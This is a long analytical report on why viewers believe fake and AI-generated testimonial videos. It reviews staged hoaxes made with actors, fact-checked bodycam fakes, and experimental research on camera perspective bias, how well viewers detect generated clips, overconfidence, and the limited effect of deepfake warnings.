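Viewers may be slow to notice that fakes have become more common. If a woman has watched 1,000 phone clips, 10 of them fake, and half of the next 100 are fake, then fakes make up only 60 of the 1,100 clips she has seen. Even if she finds out about all of them, that is a rate of about 5%, while the current rate is 50%. She would adjust sooner if she gave recent clips more weight, but she will usually find out only about the fakes that failed to fool her, and will remember the rest as real.

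Advice on spotting fakes goes out of date. In November 2025, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Michigan Public (2025) that length was a useful clue because many generated clips lasted only 8 to 10 seconds. Several leading models have since passed that limit, so viewers who still rely on length will trust some fakes. Farid also said that generated clips tend to frame their subject perfectly and to start and stop cleanly. Framing may remain a useful clue for longer, because most people who generate a video want to see its subject.

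### Fakes made with actors

Some film-makers paid to imitate real footage long before AI video generators existed. On Halloween night in 1992, the BBC showed *Ghostwatch*, a drama that posed as a live investigation of a haunted house in London. It had a writer's credit and a drama slot, but well-known presenters played themselves, and the phone number on the screen was one that real BBC programmes used. Many viewers believed it. In 1994 two doctors reported in the *British Medical Journal* that two ten-year-old boys had developed post-traumatic stress after watching it. The broadcasting regulator later criticised the BBC for only hinting that the programme was fiction. Much of the programme's credibility came from its well-known presenters and broadcaster, which an anonymous clip doesn't have.

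*The Blair Witch Project* (1999) cast three little-known actors, who used their own names and filmed themselves as students lost in the woods. A website presented them as missing people. In the best-known scene, Heather Donahue holds the camera close to her face at night, weeps and apologises to her companions' mothers and her own. The scene has nearly every feature of the tearful selfie message, years before people had phones that could film one. Some cinemagoers thought the footage was real, even though they had bought a ticket for a film.

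In June 2006 a teenager called Bree began posting on YouTube as lonelygirl15, talking to a webcam in her bedroom about her parents and her friend Daniel. That September, fans and journalists found that she was played by an actress, Jessica Rose, and that the videos' makers had links to a Hollywood talent agency. Old photographs of Rose online helped to expose her, but an invented person in a generated vlog has no past for fans to discover.

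The "Syrian hero boy" film of November 2014 is closest to the cases that cause concern now, because its makers chose a sensitive subject and released the film without saying who had made it. A boy runs through gunfire, seems to be hit, gets up and leads a girl out from behind a burned-out car. Lars Klevberg, a Norwegian director, had filmed it in Malta with two child actors, and Syrian refugees living there supplied the background voices. Marsh (2014) points out in *Fake Syria Video* that it appeared to show a war crime, the deliberate attempt to kill children. According to VICE News, several Western media outlets at first reported it as authentic, and it soon had millions of views.

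Klevberg said he wanted to start a debate about children in war and to see how the media would respond. Noema's *Filmmakers Admit To Staging Video Of Brave Syrian Boy* reported that he compared his method to a tool often used in war, which is to "make a video that claims to be real". His producer said the children's survival under fire was supposed to be a clue that the film was staged. An official at the Norwegian Film Institute, which helped pay for the film, was surprised that anyone had believed it, since the boy keeps running and there is no blood.

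But many viewers took his survival as heroism. A Human Rights Watch dispatch (2014), written after Klevberg's confession, says the video had seemed consistent with the barbarity and courage that Syrians lived with every day. It argues that he had made it easier for war criminals to dismiss credible images of abuse. This is the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake. The dispatch cites no case of anyone using the film to deny a real atrocity, so this harm was a prediction. It was a reasonable one, because outsiders had little access to Syria and depended on activists' phone clips. Edward Dark, an activist from Aleppo, told Middle East Eye that the film was "a cheap publicity stunt". Klevberg's defence also has a basic weakness, because the film had to deceive people before it could start a debate about how easily they believe such videos.

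Actors were still making fake bodycam videos in 2025. Duke (2025) examined the YouTube channel Bodycam Declassified in *Bodycam Video Does NOT Authentically Show Cop Pull Over Black Judge*, a fact-check for Lead Stories. The same actors played different officers and judges, and one police car came from "Sunny Springs, Florida", a city that doesn't exist. According to Creative Collaboration's *Staged bodycam videos are a new frontier in outrage-bait* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, the channel had more than 10.2 million views by July. Its makers said their watermarks, website and channel description made the fiction clear. But in the description they promised "real, unfiltered bodycam footage" and admitted only to re-enacting "some elements", and they mixed a few genuine recordings with the staged ones.

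The makers also complained that other accounts reposted their work as real. Miami New Times found that self-described news accounts with a combined three million Instagram followers had done this. Lead Stories was still checking the channel's videos in June 2026, and in *FAKE Bodycam Footage Shows Traffic Stop Skit Of Nervous Teen*, Thompson (2026) traced one to a street in Miami.

### The armoured-truck clip

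On 13 January 2026 a Facebook page called Bodycam Stories posted a video of a local police officer ordering the driver of a Brinks armoured truck to open the cargo hold. The caption read "He Ordered the Truck Open -- Unaware It Was a Federal Asset." Miller identified the clip as AI-generated in another Lead Stories fact-check, *Video Does NOT Really Show Local Officer Ordering Driver*.

Much of the story comes from the caption. A camera on an officer's chest can show a truck and a driver, but it can't show what the officer doesn't know. The caption adds that with the word "unaware", written by someone who already knows how the encounter ends. The plot is also familiar from Bodycam Declassified, whose titles include "Arrogant Police Officer Pulls Over Black FBI Agent and Regrets It". Viewers who have seen many such stories may find another one plausible because it follows the same pattern.

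The video has two conflicting labels. A large "AXON" timestamp in the upper right corner makes it look like a recording from a real device, but a watermark in the upper left corner of the opening screen reads "A.I. BodyCam VIDEOS". The page describes its clips as fictional footage made for entertainment.

Miller bases his case on these labels and the timestamp, not on any error in the people or the truck. He compared the timestamp with the one in genuine Axon footage of a New York state trooper rescuing a dog, and the typefaces didn't match. Duke had found the same mismatch in the actors' videos eight months earlier. Few viewers know what the genuine typeface looks like or would stop to compare.

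On a real bodycam recording, the maker's name and the date refer to a particular camera and its log. Copying them into a generated video therefore suggests that somebody could check the recording, although the timestamp can be defended as something a bodycam drama needs to look like bodycam footage.

Unlike Klevberg's film, the clip was posted on a page that was open about the fiction. Anyone who saw it elsewhere without the page's description would have had only the watermark to show that it wasn't real. Miller doesn't say how many people believed it, and some may have done so despite the watermark. Malashenko (2025) reported in *Video Of Police Chasing Person In Pickle Costume Is NOT Real* that in October 2025 some social media users described a clip of police chasing a person dressed as a pickle as an immigration raid, although the original showed the Sora logo throughout. Some of these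 users may have been joking.

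## Experiments and interviews about real footage

If viewers take rough footage as honest, they should say so when researchers ask. Many do, but with conditions.

### What audiences say about amateur footage

For the Reuters Institute's *It's Genuine, as Opposed to Manufactured* (2015), Pete Brown questioned more than 50 people, aged 16 to 87, in ten focus groups around the UK about eyewitness media, meaning photos and videos of news events by people who aren't journalists. Participants valued this material for its immediacy and authenticity, and put up with poor picture quality to get it. That doesn't mean they took poor quality as a sign of truth, since a viewer can accept a blurred clip because nothing better exists yet. Many participants saw such clips as a stop-gap until professional footage arrived.

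Participants also expected journalists to check the clips, and most would rather wait than see something false. First Draft's *Why eyewitness media is central to the future of the news industry* quotes one who thought that broadcasting an unchecked clip showed "zero quality control". Participants' trust therefore depended partly on the broadcaster, and may not extend to a clip posted by a stranger.

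Few participants wanted news organisations to label amateur footage, because they thought they could "just tell". Brown, who had spent many hours trying to work out whether unlabelled clips came from eyewitnesses or professionals, doubts this in *Eyewitness media*, an article for the BBC. All his participants took an active interest in the news, so other viewers may be less careful. People may also sound more careful in a group discussion than they are when scrolling alone.

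Laura Ahva and Maria Hellman showed focus groups in Finland and Sweden professional and citizen footage from Libya and Syria. According to Bruns's notes on their conference talk, *Audience Attitudes towards Eyewitness Footage* (2012), participants found the citizen footage more real than produced journalism but also asked whether it was genuine.

News editors are more certain about what audiences think. In the Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a study based on interviews with journalists, Chris Hamilton of the BBC recalls long discussions after the London bombings about whether viewers would accept shaky footage from the Underground tunnels. By the time of the interview, editors were looking for unsteady clips because they believed audiences equated them with authenticity, and some worried that high-definition phone footage looked too slick. The researchers didn't interview viewers, so this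 shows only what editors believed. But editors who choose shaky clips also teach viewers to expect footage of real events to be shaky.

*Measuring the Effect of Presentational Context and Image Authorship* (McDermott, Mortensen and Wertz, 2024) found less of a difference than these interviews might suggest. The experiment compared news photographs by staff photographers and by amateurs, on a news site and on social media, and credibility ratings differed only slightly. On this evidence, amateur authorship has little effect on a picture's credibility. However, the experiment used still photographs, which can't show that the person filming is running or carry a frightened voice.

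On some subjects, viewers find polished videos more credible. *Modeling Health Video Consumption Behaviors on Social Media* (2023) reports interviews with 18 people who watched health videos. They trusted videos more when professionals had made them, when the pictures, voices and music were carefully edited, and when they could see the presenter's face, though 15 of the 18 also watched health videos by ordinary users. Expertise matters more to someone who wants advice about a medicine than to someone who wants to know whether a bridge has collapsed and needs to hear from a person who was there.

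Viewers who call a video "real" or "authentic" may be describing different reactions. They may believe that an event happened, or they may feel close to the person describing it without being sure that the story is true. A video's format can also change whom viewers blame, and people in a focus group may not notice this effect in themselves. Experiments can measure belief, closeness and blame separately, but a finding about one doesn't establish how the format affects the others.

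### Video compared with text

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar has proposed that people judge whether media is credible partly by how real it seems, a rule of thumb he calls the *realism heuristic*. Video resembles direct experience more than text does, so people may believe it without examining it as closely.

In a field experiment in and around Delhi and Patna, interviewers showed 180 people a false WhatsApp story as a video, an audio clip or a text. One story was about a factory that made rice out of plastic, another presented a door-to-door clothes seller as a terrorist, and in the third, slowed-down sound made a politician seem drunk. On a seven-point scale, people rated the credibility of the video versions at 4.58 on average, compared with 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text. When asked whether the story was real or fake, 58% of those who saw a video thought it was real, compared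 with 48% for audio and 33% for text.

The evidence for the heuristic itself is weaker. Ratings of how real a story seemed did not explain the advantage of video across all participants, only among those with little interest in the subject. People who cared about the subject found the audio and text versions more credible than the video. These finer comparisons are uncertain because only about 60 people saw each format.

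*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test in the United States, with 7,609 participants, 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received nothing. The transcripts also described the important visual details, so readers had nearly the same information as viewers.

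After showing a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, the researchers asked people whether they believed he had really said public colleges should be free, and whether they agreed with him.

Video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first study and 0.28 in the second. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this puts the average viewer above about 60% of readers. Video had a much smaller effect on agreement, at 0.08 and 0.11, which puts the average viewer above only 53% or 54% of readers. The largest effect of any message on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect of any message on belief. The results varied little with age, party or political knowledge.

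A video of Sanders is good evidence that he spoke, but it is no better than a transcript as an argument about tuition fees. Similarly, a selfie message may convince viewers that a nurse complained about her hospital without convincing them that the hospital is dangerous. The experiment didn't test that case directly, because many of the claims were political opinions rather than one person's report of an event. With bodycam footage, viewers may only need to believe that the event happened, such as an officer shooting an unarmed man, for the clip to do harm.

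Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overstated video's advantage, because a transcript is duller than a well-written article. But everyone in the experiment had to look at what they received, and David Rand, one of the researchers, points out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video may attract more attention in a real feed and so reach more people. The experiment also can't show which features of a video made the difference. Most of the political advertisements were professionally produced, so the results concern video in general, not vlogs or bystander clips.

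### Speaking to the camera

In *Direct Speaker Gaze Promotes Trust in Truth-Ambiguous Statements*, Kreysa, Kessler and Schweinberger (2016) studied one feature of vlogs and selfie messages, the look into the lens. They showed people videos of a speaker making claims that few could check from memory, such as that sniffer dogs can't smell the difference between identical twins. Participants had to choose whether to believe each claim, and they believed more claims when the speaker looked into the lens than when the speaker looked away.

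This is evidence that eye contact can affect whether viewers believe a claim, not only whether they believe the speaker made it. But the researchers chose claims that participants were unlikely to have a view on. Someone who has followed a war for months will have other grounds for judging a stranger's account of it. The comparison also differs from one between a vlog and an interview, because viewers know why an interview guest looks to one side, whereas a lone speaker who avoids the lens may seem evasive.

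Researchers have studied para-social interaction, the feeling of knowing someone on screen, for longer. *IMAGINE* (2022) lists attractiveness, similarity to the viewer, age, gender and education among the things that affect its strength. Most studies have measured it with questionnaires, although experiments have become more common. A questionnaire can show that a vlogger's regular viewers like and trust her, but not whether they came to trust her because she talks to the camera or kept watching because they already trusted her.

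That paper suggests that software could adjust a face to strengthen the feeling of closeness, and so make the person seem more credible. This is plausible, but viewers can also feel close to someone without believing them. Audiences become attached to characters they know are fictional, and a viewer may doubt a celebrity's latest claim while still feeling fond of her.

### Whom the camera shows

Researchers who study bodycam footage mostly ask how viewers assign blame to the people in a recording, and seldom ask whether viewers think the recording is genuine.

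The psychologist Daniel Lassiter studied a similar question in the 1980s with videos of police interrogations. Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield review this research in *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters* (2023). They explain that viewers judge an interrogation more coercive when the camera points at the detective than when it points at the suspect or shows both equally. A camera aimed only at the suspect can therefore make a confession seem more voluntary, even though the words are the same.

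Psychologists attribute this to *illusory causation*, the tendency to see whoever stands out in the picture as the cause of what happens. *Camera perspective bias* is the resulting tendency to judge responsibility differently depending on whom the camera shows. In bodycam footage, the civilian usually fills the picture. The Appeal's *New study finds body cameras aren't objective witnesses* adds that the camera's low angle makes people look taller and might make them seem more threatening.

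### Bodycam against dashcam

The most detailed test is *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019). Its eight experiments, with 2,119 people, compared bodycam clips with dashcam clips, which show the bodycam wearer from outside. The researchers first examined 393 police videos from YouTube. On average, the officer was visible for 37% of the time in bodycam videos and 54% in dashcam videos.

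Participants then rated how intentional the wearer's actions seemed, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. All the clips were silent. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more intentional.

| Experiment | People | What they watched | Bodycam | Dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window | 5.10 | 5.61 |
| 2 | 105 | One man bumping into another | 2.66 | 3.25 |
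| 3 | 220 | One woman bumping into another | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 348 | Police clips, with no special instruction | 5.26 | 5.82 |
| 4 | | Police clips, with an instruction to take the officer's perspective | 5.12 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 260 | Police clips with a neutral outcome | 5.50 | 5.73 |
| 5 | | Police clips in which an innocent person was hurt | 5.39 | 5.86 |
| 6 | 308 | Everyday actions, bodycam wearer out of view | 4.97 | 6.40 |
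| 6 | | Everyday actions, wearer's arms or feet in view | 6.46 | 6.40 |
| 7 | 425 | Everyday actions, wearer out of view | 5.42 | 6.61 |
| 7 | | The same, with the wearer's name and photograph | 5.48 | 6.61 |
| 7 | | Everyday actions, wearer's arms or feet in view | 6.58 | 6.61 |
| 8 | 203 | A police report and a clip of a traffic incident | 3.09 | 3.63 |

In the first experiment, bodycam viewers also blamed the officers less and recommended milder punishment. The difference was larger for punishment (0.76 standard deviations) than for intent (0.43).

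Turner and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was visual salience, the idea that viewers pay less attention to a person they can hardly see and so judge that person's actions as less intentional. The second was perspective-taking, in which a view from the officer's chest would lead people to imagine themselves as the officer and excuse the officer as they would excuse themselves.

If perspective-taking explained the difference between bodycam and dashcam viewers, telling everyone to imagine the officer's thoughts should make dashcam viewers respond more like bodycam viewers. In experiment 4, the instruction led people to take the officer's perspective, but the difference did not shrink. People also want to avoid blame for bad outcomes, so bodycam viewers who identified with the officer should be especially lenient when someone innocent was hurt. In experiment 5, the difference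 between bodycam and dashcam viewers was larger in that case, at 0.47 points compared with 0.23, but this could easily have been chance. Experiment 5 had roughly 65 people in each group and could have missed a modest effect, so it counts against perspective-taking without ruling it out.

Experiments 6 and 7 tested visual salience with clips of people tipping over a cup or kicking a bin. When viewers could see the wearer's arms or feet, the difference between bodycam and dashcam disappeared. Adding the wearer's name and photograph had almost no effect, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that viewers can infer something about a person's intentions from a moving arm but not from a photograph. If so, visible arms may matter for the information they provide as well as the attention they attract. The camera angle may also have contributed, because the camera was on the chest when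 the body was out of view and on the shoulder when it was visible.

In a further analysis of all 26 videos from the experiments, the action seemed more intentional the longer the wearer was on screen. Once the researchers accounted for this, the type of camera no longer made a reliable difference.

Across the eight experiments, the pooled correlation between camera view and judgements of intent was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.38. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The researchers grouped bodycam clips that showed arms or feet with the dashcam clips, so the figure isn't a pure comparison of bodycam and dashcam.

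### The puzzle in the eighth experiment

For the last experiment, Turner and colleagues recruited people in Chicago who were eligible for jury service. They all read an edited version of a real police report. In the report, an officer knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, and the startled driver accelerated and crashed. Some participants read only the report, while others also watched the bodycam or dashcam recording. They then rated the officer's intent and decided, for each of four charges, whether to indict (send the case to trial).

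As before, bodycam viewers saw less intent than dashcam viewers. People who read only the report saw the least, with an average of 2.10, compared with 3.09 for bodycam viewers. Yet 76% of these readers chose to indict for aggravated battery, compared with 60% of dashcam viewers and 49% of bodycam viewers. Bodycam viewers were also the least likely to indict for assault and battery. On the fourth charge, official misconduct, the differences were too small to be reliable.

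Bodycam viewers therefore saw more intent than the readers did, but indicted less often. Perceived intent predicted indictment only weakly. The researchers suspect this is partly because readers imagined something different from what viewers saw. If readers pictured a worse crash than the clip showed, for instance, they could have wanted charges without thinking the officer meant any harm.

Seven of the eight experiments had no group without video, so they can't show whether bodycam footage makes an officer's actions seem less deliberate than no video would, or whether dashcam footage makes them seem more deliberate. In the one experiment with such a group, both kinds of video raised the ratings of intent. The finding about charges comes from a single incident, and participants decided alone, whereas real grand jurors discuss the case.

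### Mixed results from other experiments

Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019), in *Look there!*, also found that people who watched bodycam footage thought the officer's behaviour was more justified, and chose milder punishments, than people who saw surveillance footage of the same encounter. But when the researchers compared bodycam with bystander footage, they found a difference in only one of four encounters. They conclude that the bias towards the officer arises mainly when officers use their own bodies to restrain someone. A camera attached to the uniform can't capture some of those movements well, although they help to show what the officer intended.

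Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Body-worn camera footage in the news* (Poirier, Collin-Santerre and Boivin, 2022) tested how the camera view affects viewers of a television report. According to Pyo and colleagues, the study compared footage of a violent encounter from a bodycam, a phone and a security camera. Viewers judged the officer more harshly when they saw the bodycam version. Boivin (2017) found that police candidates judged an intervention differently when they saw it from a bodycam instead of a surveillance camera. Pyo and colleagues report that the candidates' opinion was more negative with the bodycam. University students showed no such effect.

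Distance may explain some of this. Viewers of the bodycam version in the 2017 experiment thought the subject was further from the officer, which could make force seem less necessary. In *Explaining the Body-Worn Camera Perspective Bias*, a later interview study by Boivin, Faubert and colleagues (2020), people without police experience said they found distances hard to judge in bodycam footage. The first-person view encouraged interviewees to imagine themselves in the scene, but mainly experienced officers, and to a lesser extent candidates, could put themselves in a similar situation. The two studies differ on who is most susceptible, since the experiment suggested that training increases the bias and the interviews suggested that experience reduces it.

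The strongest evidence against a general effect comes from Pyo and colleagues, who hired actors to play a driver and an officer in a routine traffic stop. They recorded the two-minute scene, with sound, from the positions of the officer, the driver and a bystander. Each of 830 participants watched one version. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of the officer's fairness were nearly identical: 5.82 for the officer's view, 5.93 for the driver's and 5.90 for the bystander's. On one of four measures, participants who watched the bystander's version rated the officer slightly more favorably, after statistical adjustment for their backgrounds.

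The researchers suggest that perspective matters only in contentious encounters, and most earlier studies that found an effect did use violent ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and colleagues found an effect with clips of people tipping over cups. A better explanation may be that those clips left it unclear whether the person acted on purpose, whereas the intent of a polite officer writing a ticket is obvious. The studies also measured different judgments, and a viewer can think that an officer acted deliberately and still think he was fair.

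The direction of any bias from a generated bodycam clip is therefore hard to predict. If viewers think the clip is genuine, the view from the chest should affect them much as it would in a real recording, because the effect depends on what is in the picture. That view could lead them to excuse a rough arrest, but the findings of Poirier and colleagues show that it could also make the officer look worse.

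### What viewers already think

In the traffic-stop experiment, participants' existing opinion of the police predicted their judgement of the officer far better than the camera position did. People who thought their local police shared their values were more likely to approve of what they saw. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier study of mock jurors in which attitudes to the police shaped judgements of an officer whether or not the jurors had seen the bodycam footage.

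In *Camera point-of-view exacerbates racial bias*, participants watched eight videos of police using force, four from bodycams and four from onlookers, and judged whether the police had acted fairly. Their bias against dark-skinned citizens was stronger when they watched the bodycam videos.

Information from outside the footage also affects how viewers judge it. In *But did they get it “right”?*, Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022) showed all participants the same bodycam video but gave each person one of four accounts of how the encounter ended. Participants considered the officers' actions more appropriate when they had learned that the civilian was holding a weapon. This experiment supports what Schneider saw in YouTube comments on bodycam videos.

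Public events can also change the effect of a recording. *Public Perceptions of the Justifiability of Police Shootings* (Culhane, Boman and Schweitzer, 2016) used a real bodycam recording in which an officer enters a flat and shoots a man who walks toward him with a knife. Between May and July 2014, 404 people watched the video, listened to its sound or read a transcript. Those who saw or heard the shooting were more likely than readers to think it was justified. In August a police officer killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, and protests followed across the country. In a repeat of the experiment that October with 432 people, those who watched the video were the most likely to think the shooting was unjustified, and those who only heard it were the least likely. Both groups came from the same recruitment website, so the news from Ferguson is a likelier explanation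 than a difference between the participants, though the design can't rule out such a difference.

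## Experiments with AI-generated video

Researchers have mostly asked whether viewers can tell generated video from real footage. This is a more basic question than whether viewers judge an officer correctly in real bodycam footage. The researchers mix real and generated clips and ask people to sort them.

### Sensitivity and bias

The percentage of correct answers depends on both how well people can tell the clips apart and which answer they prefer when unsure. Someone who answers "real" every time, without watching any clips, will get all the real ones right and all the generated ones wrong.

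Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. The hit rate, H, is the share of generated clips that a viewer calls generated. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real clips that the same viewer calls generated. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

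c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity* (d′) is 0 for people who can't tell real clips from generated ones and higher for people who are better at it. *Response bias* (c) is 0 for people with no preference for either answer, positive for those who lean towards "real" and negative for those who lean towards "generated".

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each watch 100 generated clips and 100 real ones. Ana flags 69 of the generated clips and 31 of the real ones as fake, Ben flags 50 and 16, and Carla flags 84 and 50. All three are about equally good at telling the two kinds apart (d′ ≈ 1), and between 67% and 69% of their answers are right. But Ben is reluctant to call a clip fake (c = 0.5) and misses half of the fakes, while Carla is quick to do so (c = −0.5) and dismisses half of the real videos. Generated testimony is most likely to deceive viewers like Ben, but people with genuine footage are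 also harmed when viewers like Carla don't believe it.

### How well viewers do

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests, which recruited 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person judged 18 silent clips of everyday subjects, such as someone making avocado toast. Half were generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. They had some ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart (average d′ = 0.66) and almost no preference for either answer (average c = 0.02).

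In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. Overall accuracy was 60%, but it depended heavily on how the clip was generated. Participants recognised as AI-generated 79% of the clips that animated a still picture, 49% of those that extended a real video beyond its original frame, and 43% of those generated from text alone. They judged the text-to-video clips real 57% of the time, compared with 64% for genuine footage. The study used only six clips of each AI-generated type, and all the text-to-video clips came from Veo 3, so the result may be due more to that model than to the method.

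Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues correctly identified 64% of the real clips and, on average, 57% of the generated ones, so they mistook fakes for real videos more often than the reverse. This suggests a slight bias towards "real", although the paper concludes that viewers were consistently biased towards assuming that videos were synthetic. Some of the generated clips were extended videos, in which part of each picture was real, so "real" was an understandable answer. Excluding them raises the rate for generated clips to 61%, which still shows no bias towards "AI". The paper's conclusion does hold for one group of clips, the real footage of natural environments, about half of which participants took for AI.

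Of these experiments, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing testimonial formats. Every clip shows one person speaking casually to a camera, as in a vlog, or giving an official statement or studio interview. An AI model described each of 271 real clips, and seven video models generated matching fakes from the descriptions. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a selection of the clips, cut to five seconds and without sound. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips.

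The table compares the three studies. Xue and colleagues averaged d′ and c across participants, while the other values follow from the overall percentages.

| Study | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Shykula and colleagues | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |

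Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which is misleading. Viewers flagged 52.6% of the fakes and 24% of the real clips, and the two rates would have been about equal if they had been guessing. Their sensitivity was the highest of the three groups, though their background may have helped. They missed so many fakes because they leaned strongly towards answering "real". One possible reason is that they judged these clips in the same session as older kinds of deepfake, such as face swaps, which they caught more easily. Someone looking for a face that slips out of place may accept a clip without that flaw as real.

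Viewers could barely distinguish some models' clips from real video. They identified as fake only 25.2% of the clips that one version of LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, had made from the first frame of a real video, almost exactly the rate at which they called genuine clips fake. In the earlier study, people had most easily spotted the animated pictures made by an LTX model, so advice based on that result would have been out of date within a year. At the other extreme, participants caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0. Shykula and colleagues made their commercial clips in March 2026, and several of the makers have released newer models since.

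Deepfake tests with sound show a similar bias toward judging videos authentic. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* reports 960 judgements from online workers on 96 videos, some of which had altered sound, altered pictures or both. The workers rarely called an authentic video manipulated, but they missed many manipulations. Combining ten people's answers made the verdicts more consistent but did not catch the fakes that nearly everyone had missed.

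All of these people knew they were looking for fakes, which changes how people watch. An eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), found that viewers' eye movements depended on whether they thought a clip was generated, but not significantly on whether it was. People who suspect that a clip is fake search it for anomalies, which someone scrolling through a feed may never do. People therefore probably notice a smaller share of fakes in ordinary life than in the laboratory.

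### Certainty and sharing

Xue and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of each answer. On average they were 63.7% sure and 62.5% right, but their confidence varied little with their ability. The worst-performing quarter overestimated their accuracy, getting 45% right while being 62% sure, and the best quarter underestimated theirs, getting 82% right while being 67% sure.

Participants then rated how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends. Those with more excess certainty, meaning certainty beyond what their accuracy justified, were more willing to share. The association was modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for a typical difference in excess certainty between people. It reversed for clips that the viewer judged to be AI-generated, where more excess certainty went with less willingness to share. This makes sense if certainty leads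 people to act on their conclusions, so that they share clips they are sure are real, including fakes, and don't share those they are sure are AI-generated.

The finding is a correlation, and participants gave all three answers about a clip in a row, so the first could have influenced the others. Outside the study, people don't usually have to decide where a video came from before they forward it. People who rated their own AI literacy highly did somewhat better at the task but overestimated their performance by more, so teaching people about AI may make them both more accurate and more overconfident.

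### Sound and visible flaws

Silent clips leave out most of a vlog or selfie message. The researchers used them for practical reasons, since Midjourney's clips had no sound and picture and sound plainly didn't match in many of the others that Xue and colleagues generated. Participants would probably have caught more of the fakes with the sound on. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) shows two clips, one from Veo 3.1 and one from Sora 2, that passed as real without sound but failed with it, though the judges there appear to have been AI models. Developers have since worked hard on speech, so sound may now help a fake more than it harms it. No detection study has tested this on people with the models of late 2026.

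Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, kept the sound and tested how visible and audible flaws affect the credibility of what a speaker says. Participants watched a presenter talk to the camera about viruses and rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, with 333 people, a double image lowered the average rating from 6.2 to 5.8. In the second, with 355 people, a fainter double image, an echo on the voice, and sound that lagged a second behind the lips made no reliable difference compared with the untouched video. In the third, 365 people saw the presenter with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, both or neither. Only the combination reliably lowered credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64.

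This is compatible with the idea that roughness looks honest, since viewers expect a science lesson to be polished. The group that saw the fully synthetic version still rated its message as highly credible, at 5.64, which may be more striking because more than half of them thought somebody had altered it. The rating is reasonable because a lesson about measles, unlike a selfie message, doesn't rest on the speaker's own word.

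In all three experiments, people who believed the video was altered found it less credible, including some who were watching the untouched recording. In the third, 14% of those who saw the real video thought it had been altered, and another 39% weren't sure. The researchers collected their data in 2023, using tools that pasted a small animated face onto the presenter, and tested only one video per condition. Newer generators leave fewer flaws, so flaws presumably reduce credibility less now, but people still find a video less credible when they suspect it is fake, even if the speaker is real.

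The closest thing to an experiment on voice came about partly by accident. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) generated a podcast clip in which a woman with either a British or an Indian accent says she saw a local politician flee a hit-and-run. The British participants found the Indian-accented witness more reliable, thought her less likely to be a deepfake, and were more willing to consider the politician guilty. The researchers had expected them to trust the British accent more, based on earlier research on accent prejudice.

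The researchers suggest that people notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well. Among British participants who received no warning, those who suspected a fake judged the politician less guilty than those who didn't when the accent was British, but this link was weak and uncertain for the Indian accent. The study used only one voice for each accent, so the difference could also come from the voices themselves. If the researchers' explanation is right, generated testimony is harder to detect when the speaker's accent is unfamiliar to viewers.

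### Believing a video after a warning

If viewers can't reliably spot fakes, warning them might help. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. They made their own videos, which told two stories about fictional people and events in testimonial formats. In one, a local official appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. In the other, a vegan influencer confesses to her followers that somebody saw her eating a burger.

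Participants rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". In the second experiment, some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table gives the average ratings.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the official | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
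| Real recording of the actor | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group, which heard slot machine noise over the confession, averaged −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed more than half of the deepfake's effect, but not all. Some warned viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said afterwards that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 54% of them still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the influencer experiment, half still relied on the video.

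The researchers themselves raise a good objection, which is that the official doesn't exist, so participants can't investigate him or wonder what his enemies might gain. Someone who reads that a fictional man appears in a fake video may treat the confession as part of the plot and answer as they would about a character in a film. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but people don't always explain such assumptions. The experiments show that a warning can leave a video's influence in place, but they are weaker evidence that people go on believing a fake about a real person.

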